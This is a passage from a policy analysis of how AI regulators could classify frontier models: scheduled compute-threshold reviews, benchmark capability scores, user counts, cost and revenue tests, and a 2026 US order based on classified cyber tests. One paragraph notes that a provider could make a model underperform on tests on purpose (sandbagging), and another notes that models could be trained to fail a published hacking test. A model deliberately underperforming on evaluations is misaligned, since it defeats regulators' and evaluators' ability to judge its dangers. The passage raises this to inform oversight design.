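A regulator can review the threshold regularly instead of tying it to a formula. Erben and colleagues propose two reviews a year, with advice from technical experts. Each review would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much more capable recent models have become and how much algorithms have improved. To keep covering about the same number of frontier models until the next review, the regulator would have to allow for training compute to roughly double.

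They also want regulators to publish non-binding forecasts of future thresholds, so that developers do not discover halfway through a training run, which typically takes two to six months, that their obligations have changed. An emergency procedure could deal with a sudden breakthrough, and a minimum interval between changes would give companies some stability.

Reviews on a fixed schedule also have weaknesses. Developers can time their projects around them, and six months is a long time in this field. Erben and colleagues therefore lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent body with its own technical staff, which could react sooner and would gain experience, though companies would be less certain about when the threshold might change.

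In the EU, the legal procedure limits how much a faster review could achieve. Objections are normally allowed for three to six months, so a change decided at one review might take effect only when the next was due. The Commission's record since 2025 is also discouraging, because it had the power to act, a published recommendation and pressure from two large member states, yet had announced no result more than a year later. A legal deadline for publishing a decision, even one to keep 10^25, would at least force the Commission to give reasons.

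A review could draw on the compute totals notified to the AI Office and on the Office's own tests of released models. Algorithmic progress is the hardest to measure, because experiments at frontier scale are extremely expensive. Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators could fund targeted ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component of a training method at a time and measure the effect. Such studies would not rely on developers' claims, although results from small models may not hold for large ones.

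### Classifying models by their test scores

The legal test in Article 51 is capability, so the most direct alternative is to measure it. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose a method in another study for the Joint Research Centre:

1. Choose a varied set of benchmarks. Their examples are MMLU-Pro for general knowledge, GPQA-diamond for advanced science, the hardest level of the MATH test, and HumanEval for programming.
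2. Collect many models' scores and apply principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models.
3. Use the weights to give every model a single capability score.
4. Choose a reference model. Models that score above the level it sets have high-impact capabilities.

The regulator would choose the reference model on legal, policy and risk grounds, since statistics cannot show how much capability is too much. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose updating the method every six months and having a multidisciplinary expert group oversee the choice of benchmarks.

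Suppose the four tests have weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the reference model scores 70, 50, 60 and 80, for a combined score of 64. A new model with scores of 75, 45, 70 and 90 gets 68 and counts as high-impact, although it is weaker at science. A specialised model with scores of 40, 40, 50 and 98 gets only 54, even though it is the best at programming. A regulator worried mainly about cyberattacks would most want to find this specialised model, but the combined score would miss it. The regulator would therefore also need a separate limit for each dangerous ability.

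If the regulator keeps the same reference model, more models pass it every year, as they would a fixed threshold. If the regulator replaces the reference model as the frontier advances, models drop out of the class even though they are as capable as before.

Test scores are easier to check than training compute. The AI Office cannot repeat a whole training run, but it can repeat a test on a released model for comparatively little money. It would not have to accept the provider's score, and independent researchers could often run the same test.

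A provider could still cheat by making the model underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or by submitting a different version from the one it sells. But companies usually want to advertise high scores, and a model that did badly in the official test and well with paying customers would soon attract attention. Erben and colleagues note that scores also depend on how testers phrase the questions, and that a low score may only mean the testers failed to bring out an ability the model has.

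Benchmark scores come too late to replace compute as an early warning, and a provider's forecast of them would need checking. Benchmarks would work better as a second trigger, which Article 51(3) already allows the Commission to add. The compute threshold would cover large models before training, with the benchmark trigger adding efficient ones at release. Neither would cover models that a company trains with little compute and uses only internally.

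### Counting users, costs or companies

A model can cause widespread harm without being especially capable if enough people use it. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a Joint Research Centre study, led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy, on classifying models by their number of users. Millions of daily conversations with a biased or misleading model could gradually reinforce stereotypes or distort what the public believes. Under the proposal, providers would send the AI Office monthly user numbers for their own products and for access through APIs. Providers with only a few thousand users would be exempt from reporting, and models with millions could face additional oversight.

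Most companies already track these numbers, so reporting them would take little extra work. But the figures would still come from the provider, and some would be hard to interpret. One person may have several accounts, and a business that buys access through an API may serve a million people whom the model's developer never sees. App-store rankings and web-traffic estimates could reveal a large understatement for a consumer chatbot, but would show little about business use.

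User numbers also measure a different risk. Even a dangerous model has no customers before its release or if its developer uses it only internally. CADE notes that counting users could bring more providers under the rules and would require the regulator to develop expertise in social effects such as misinformation. User numbers make sense as an additional criterion, which Annex XIII of the act already allows the Commission to consider, but they cannot replace a measure meant to find frontier models.

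Erben and colleagues considered a threshold based on training cost feasible but saw little benefit in it, although cost looks more intuitive than a count of operations. This was partly because there is no standard way to decide whether salaries and earlier experiments count. They put the equivalent of 10^25 operations at about $7 million. Changes in chip prices would also alter how much compute a cost threshold corresponded to, for reasons unrelated to capability. At one-year contract prices and 40% utilisation, $7 million rented enough H100 time for about 5.9 × 10^24 operations in October 2025 but only 4.2 × 10^24 in March 2026. A developer that owns its chips would have to choose a notional rent, and that choice would affect how much training it could do below the threshold.

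The regulator could also base the threshold on the company instead of the model. California and New York already use a revenue test, but only for developers that have also crossed 10^26 operations. Without the compute condition, a revenue test would cover a large developer however efficiently it trained its models. It could also cover models that the company never released. A company-level threshold suits duties such as protecting model weights and assessing internal use, which depend on how the whole company works.

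Revenue is a poor sign of frontier research, though. A well-funded start-up can train a leading model before it sells anything, while a large retailer may have no interest in training one. Spending on AI research is a better sign, but the limit is hard to choose. A limit of $500 million a year would match the cost of one current frontier run, yet renting the chips for 10^26 operations costs only about $192 million at October 2026 prices.

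Revenue is the best-documented of these figures because auditors check it at many large companies. Research spending is less certain because a company may report a research total without separating out AI, and a group can move costs between subsidiaries or count some training as a cost of running its products. Annual accounts also appear months after the money was spent. A regulator would still need its own definition of AI research and the right to see invoices, and it would end up examining many of the same cloud bills and chip records it needs to check compute.

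### Letting the government choose the models

The United States has moved away from compute thresholds at the federal level. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on AI and cybersecurity relies on tests of what models can do, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA's director then decides which models are "covered frontier models". The agencies have 60 days to set up the process (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*).

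Developers of covered models can voluntarily give the government access 30 days before public release, and share the model early with selected operators of critical infrastructure so that they can repair weaknesses. According to Axios, the presidential adviser David Sacks secured the 30-day window and kept the framework voluntary, although others wanted it to be compulsory. The order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

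| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order of June 2026 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | More than 10^26 operations | Designation after classified cyber tests | More than 10^25 operations |
| Who supplies the result | The developer | Government agencies | The provider |
| When it is available | Before training, as an estimate | Once there is a model to test | Before training, as an estimate |
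| What follows | Compulsory reports | Voluntary access before release | Compulsory testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |

The new design lets the agencies test directly for an ability that worries them, without having to believe a developer's figure. An efficient model is also not exempt just because its training took too few operations. But the order covers a narrower set of dangers than either compute threshold. A model that helps people make biological weapons would not meet a cyber test if it were mediocre at hacking.

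Because the test is secret, others cannot easily check its results. Officials have good reason not to publish the details of a test of hacking ability, since developers could train their models to fail it and attackers could learn from it. But without those details, developers cannot reliably predict whether their models will qualify, and outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA treats competitors alike.

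Another problem is that the framework is voluntary. The agencies need access to a model before release to find out whether it is dangerous enough to cover, and the developer can refuse. They could test it after release, but by then the 30 days meant for repairing weaknesses would be gone. The order asks for the models themselves, so the government may see more than it could under Biden's order, and Crowell & Moring consider it broader in reach for that reason. Unlike Biden's order, though, it cannot compel a company to answer.

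The firm also notes that Congress and the states are considering their own proposals. A compulsory version of the federal scheme would need a rule for deciding which untested models developers must submit. That rule could be a training-compute threshold, if it were low enough to include leading models trained with relatively little compute. The government would again depend on developers to report the figure.
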